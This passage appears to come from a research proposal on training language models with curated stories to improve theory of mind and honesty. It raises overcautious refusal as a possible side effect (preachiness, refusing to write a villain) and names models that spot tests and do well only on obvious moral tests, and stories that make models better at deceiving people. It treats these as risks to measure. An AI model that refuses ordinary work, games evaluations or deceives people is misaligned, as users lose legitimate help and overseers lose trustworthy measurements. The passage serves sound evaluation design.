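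If models in every arm recognised tests equally often, their recognition would affect all the scores but couldn't explain a difference between arms. But the training text could change how well a model recognises tests, as OpenAI suggested its documents about AI might have done. That is a good reason to write the stories about people and leave out laboratories and shutdown threats.

To check whether models are responding to signs of a test, researchers can ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether a prompt looks like one, and compare the answers across arms. They can also write each dilemma twice, once as an obvious moral test and once as a routine office task with the same temptation. If the story-trained models are more honest only in the obvious version, the stories have probably taught them how to do well on moral tests. The games need the same checks, because recent models can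 usually tell what an experiment about shared resources is for.

### Later training and side effects

Every model should go through the same post-training and be tested before and after it. The results after post-training matter most for MASK, which requires an assistant that can follow instructions. A further training stage should reward success at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and coding, because OpenAI found that the effects of its documents faded after that kind of training.

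Fine-tuning may also add noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned the same model repeatedly, changing only the seed. Scores varied about twice as much as the 3.4-point margin of error from using 1,000 questions. If that margin is the usual 95% range, the standard deviation between seeds was about 3.5 points, and two arms of five models would have to differ by about 7 points for the test to detect the difference reliably. An honesty result might therefore need many more models than a theory of mind result. Post-training each model several times would help show how much of the noise comes from this stage.

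Curated stories could also do harm. Tice and colleagues' documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by up to 4 percentage points. A model trained on stories about honest characters might also become preachy, adding moral advice to a pasta recipe or refusing to write a convincing villain. Raters who don't know which arm a reply came from could count such cases. They should also check whether the model keeps legitimate secrets, such as a surprise party or another customer's address.

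The stories might also make a model better at deceiving people, whether or not it is told to, and an honesty test won't reveal this. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK honesty scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation would have had to be nearly 0.6 to reach significance, so this is weak evidence that honesty and deceptive skill are unrelated. It is still a reason to measure deceptive skill separately, by telling each model to deceive an opponent in a game and recording how often it succeeds.

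### Predictions to fix in advance

Six arms make 15 possible pairs, which means 45 comparisons across three outcomes. Even if the texts had no effect, about two of these would be statistically significant by chance. Researchers should therefore publish the few comparisons that matter, and what each result would mean, before they train anything.

| Explanation | Theory of mind | Honesty and cooperation |
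|---|---|---|
| Child-like route | Stories with beliefs and reasons beat both the stripped stories and the matching exposition, including in new situations | The same arm is more honest in situations unlike the stories, and cooperates selectively |
| Imitation of characters | No difference between arms | Both story arms improve about equally, mainly in situations like the stories |
| Information about minds, in any form | Both arms with beliefs and reasons improve equally | Both may improve, or neither |
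| Better understanding without better conduct | Stories with beliefs and reasons do best | No improvement, or more skilful lies |
| No effect of fiction | Stories match exposition, and novels match web text | The same |

"Child-like" here means that the model's results depend on the stories as the four conditions at the start require. It doesn't mean that children have passed the same test.

The prediction in the imitation row assumes that the honest act is the same in both kinds of story. If Daniel's example is enough to teach honesty, including his reasons should make no difference. Researchers could sharpen this test by giving the honest characters a harmless habit like those used in *Story Imprinting*, such as offering tea whenever they admit something. If the assistant became more honest only in conversations where it also began offering users tea, imitation would be the most likely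 explanation.

The fourth row shows the pattern from the candy game, where training honest three-year-olds to understand false beliefs led them to lie. This would be a bad result for a developer, but it would look like a success in an experiment that measured only theory of mind.

To draw the conclusion in the last row, researchers should name the smallest effect they would care about, say 3 points, and show that the results rule it out, because a noisy experiment can miss a real effect. With ten models in each arm and a standard deviation of 1.5, they could rule out a 3-point effect if the measured difference between stories and exposition was below about 1.8 points. For theory of mind, they should also require the untouched models to score above chance on the false-belief stories, because otherwise a lack of difference between the arms may only mean that the models were too small.
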